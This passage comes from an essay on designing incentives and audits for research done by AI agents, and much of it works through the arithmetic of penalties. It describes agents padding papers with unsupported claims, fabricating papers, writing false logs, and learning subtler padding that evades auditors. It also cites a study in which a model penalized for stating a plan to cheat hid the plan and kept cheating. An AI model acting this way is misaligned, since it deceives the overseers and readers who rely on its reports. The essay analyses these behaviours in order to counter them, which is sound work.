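Counting a paper toward every author's limit stops co-authors from taking turns, but it can hurt a supervisor who makes a real contribution to the work of six students. Under STOC's rule, one of the six papers would have to omit the supervisor's name or wait for another conference.

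### Three recent works for a job

Limits on submissions don't remove the reward for a long publication list. To change that, a group of theoretical computer scientists urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them, Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026).

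A fourth recent paper would then add nothing to an application. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, reading time would fall from 4,000 hours to 600 if all their papers were recent. Committees could judge the work itself, though 600 hours is still a lot for one appointment.

Applicants could combine several results into one long paper. They could also have an agent write 100 papers and list the best three, but they would have little reason to publish the other 97. Because the limit doesn't cover earlier work, it also favors people who built up long lists before July 2026. British researchers changed where they published when assessors began judging selected works, so such a rule can plausibly change what people aim for. But many universities would need to adopt it, because a candidate who is also applying to universities that count papers still has a reason to publish all 100.

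### Rewards for distinct findings

Developers can change an agent's reward without waiting for universities. They could use a score that combines precision with coverage, like the F1 reward that Ryu and colleagues used to train a small model to criticize papers. Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model without this training, covered 73.8% of the known good criticisms, but only 29.3% of the criticisms it made were good, for an average F1 of 39.1%. The small model scored 45.1%, and it still scored higher than Claude Opus 5 when a different AI model did the grading.

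Coverage is harder to measure in research, because nobody has a complete list of the findings in a new dataset. A developer could hide known effects in artificial data or compare the agent's results with those of several expert teams. Either method would reward the agent for finding what somebody already knew and give it no extra credit for a discovery nobody expected.

The formula also lets an agent raise its score by repeating a sound finding, which adds nothing to coverage but counts again towards precision. Suppose a dataset contains six sound findings, and an agent reports three of them along with one unsound claim. Its precision is 75%, its coverage is 50% and its F1 is 60%. If it repeats one of the sound findings four more times, its precision rises to 87.5% and its F1 to 64%. The developer can prevent this by merging duplicates before calculating precision.

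Another option is to value the whole set of findings and give each new one credit only for what it adds:

credit = V(S with the new finding) − V(S)

Here S is the set of findings so far, and V is its value. If one complete paper on the three lettuce varieties is worth 10, three separate papers with the same content are also worth 10 in total, so splitting brings no extra reward. An identical analysis a month later adds nothing. However, V should include some credit for replications, or the agent will have no reason to replicate a result that needs confirmation.

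Ryu and colleagues compared rewarding a model for its whole list of criticisms with rewarding it for each criticism. The model rewarded for the whole list reached an F1 of 45.1%, compared with 37.1% for the model rewarded for each criticism. But the second model also wrote its criticisms one at a time instead of all at once, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

A person or program also has to decide which findings are distinct. Software that compares texts can miss reworded duplicates, and it might favor unrelated trivia over five closely related results that together explain something.

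### Counting failures as well

Reporting every attempt makes a list of successes easier to judge. An agent that tests 20 false ideas at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If readers know that the agent ran 20 tests, they can demand a threshold of 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which reduces that chance to about 5%.

A developer comparing agents can also divide the number of successful outputs by the number of attempts to get a success rate. Reporting attempts takes little extra work if software records every run automatically.

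The rate is still easy to manipulate if the owner decides what counts as an attempt. An owner could call the first 50 runs preliminary and start counting once one looked promising. Registering the question before the first run would prevent much of this, but registration suits a planned experiment better than exploration, in which the agent may change its question several times.

### A status for each claim

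A published paper usually presents all its claims as if they were equally well supported. It could instead label each claim as checked by a proof assistant, reproduced by another team, reviewed only by an AI system or not checked at all. Readers could then use one well-supported result without trusting the rest of the paper. If somebody found a flaw in a checking program, as happened with the limits on optimization problems in the swarm experiment, they could downgrade only the affected claims.

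These labels matter more when an agent does the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that publishing relies on authors having checked their work before reviewers look at it, and that this check may never have happened. A label such as "not checked by any person" would at least let reviewers know that it hadn't.

But a count of checked claims could become the new target. An agent could add 40 trivial statements that a proof assistant accepts and leave the main claim unchecked, and 40 of the paper's 41 claims would then be verified. A paper should therefore state first whether its main claim has been checked, and nobody should total the checked claims.

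Mandatory logs would give checkers something to compare with the paper. In the test by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, a language model was much better at identifying flawed papers when it had such records. Avasthi proposes that arXiv quickly process papers that link their claims to raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did, while papers without such evidence wait. Avasthi argues that honest researchers produce this record anyway and that faking it convincingly on a large scale is much harder.

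An agent can write a false log almost as easily as a false paper, so the second part of that argument depends on who writes the log. You and colleagues mention an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but they could fool it with invented justifications. A log is more trustworthy if the software that runs the agent writes it automatically and the agent can't edit it. Even then, someone has to compare the log with the paper. An owner could also run the agent elsewhere until it succeeded, then repeat only the successful run with logging turned on.

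### How large a penalty has to be

If nobody can check every claim, auditors can check a random sample and punish padding, meaning unsupported claims added to increase the count. Suppose each padded claim earns 1 point and costs almost nothing to produce. Auditors examine 10% of claims and recognize 80% of the padded ones they examine, so they catch 8% of all padding. A padded claim that they catch loses its point and incurs a penalty P. Its expected reward is

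0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × P

Padding is unprofitable only if the penalty P exceeds 11.5. If a padded claim kept its point when auditors caught it, the penalty would have to exceed 12.5. In general, if auditors catch a share q of padded claims and those claims lose their points, the penalty must exceed (1 − q)/q.

| Claims audited | Padding recognized in an audit | Padding caught overall | Penalty must exceed |
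|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 61.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 24 |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.5 |

With a penalty of 11.5, a claim's expected reward equals its chance of being sound. A claim that is certain to be unsound therefore earns nothing, but one with a 5% chance of being sound still earns 0.05 on average. The agent with ten possible results, whose chances of being sound ranged from 95% to 5%, would still report all ten. With a penalty of 24, only claims that were more likely than not to be sound would be worth reporting. The agent would then report five, and its precision would rise from 50% to 75%.

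Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 5% of the sound claims they examine, a penalty of 11.5 means an honest agent loses an average of 0.06 points per claim. Auditing only 2% of claims and raising the penalty to 61.5 keeps this average the same, but the agent then loses 62.5 points on one sound claim in 1,000. A penalty that large could end a human author's career over an auditor's mistake.

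### What a penalty means for an agent

An agent has no salary or reputation to lose. During training, a penalty is a deduction from the reward. When a developer chooses between versions of an agent, a penalty lowers a version's score, and the developer may discard it. After training, a penalty can change the agent's behavior only if the agent learns about it and takes it into account. In the simulated conference that Li and colleagues ran, the threat of missing two rounds did not stop Qwen from fabricating papers.

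In training, a very large penalty may not make up for rare audits. The method that Ryu and colleagues used compares each draft's score with those of other drafts in its group and, in its standard form, divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores. If six equally good drafts each contain one padded claim and auditors catch only one of the drafts, the adjustment against that draft is the same whether the penalty is 11.5 or 1,000. If each draft has an 8% chance of being caught, 61% of such groups would contain no caught draft and so provide no training signal about padding. A developer would do better to audit more drafts, which is practical when a program can do the checking.

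Outside training, the penalty has to affect the agent's owner. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI model had written, as 404 Media reported. Someone who would have used both monthly slots would lose 24 submissions. If each is worth as much as the padded paper, the ban deters padding when more than 4% of padded papers lead to a ban. The ban is a much weaker deterrent for someone who only wanted to submit one paper.

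Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects honest authors but makes dishonest ones less likely to be caught. It is easier to prove that a reference was invented than that a paper was unnecessary or a result selective. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale.

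### When penalties teach concealment

Penalties discourage the padding that auditors catch, but they may not reduce padding overall. Suppose auditors recognize 80% of crude padding but only 20% of a subtler kind. If they audit 10% of claims and the penalty is 11.5 points, crude padding earns nothing on average, while subtle padding still earns 0.75 points per claim. Training would therefore favor subtle padding, even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

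The audit results could then look like progress even if there were just as much padding as before. Among 1,000 padded claims, half crude and half subtle, auditors would expect to catch 50. If all 1,000 became subtle, they would expect to catch only 20, a 60% drop.

There is direct evidence that penalties can have this effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning but continued to cheat. An audit of research would penalize unsupported claims rather than stated intentions, so the effect might be weaker if auditors repeated the audited experiments instead of judging the text.

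Developers can look for concealment by keeping a second, more thorough audit separate from training. If the first audit finds less padding over time but the second finds as much as ever, the agent has probably learned to hide padding from the first. This works only while developers don't use the second audit as a reward too. It also requires expensive checks that don't directly improve the agent.

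Agents also need an alternative to hiding weak claims. A developer could let an agent label a claim as tentative, with no penalty if it turned out to be wrong. But if tentative claims earned even 0.1 points each, an agent could collect 10 points by adding 100 of them, so tentative claims should earn nothing.
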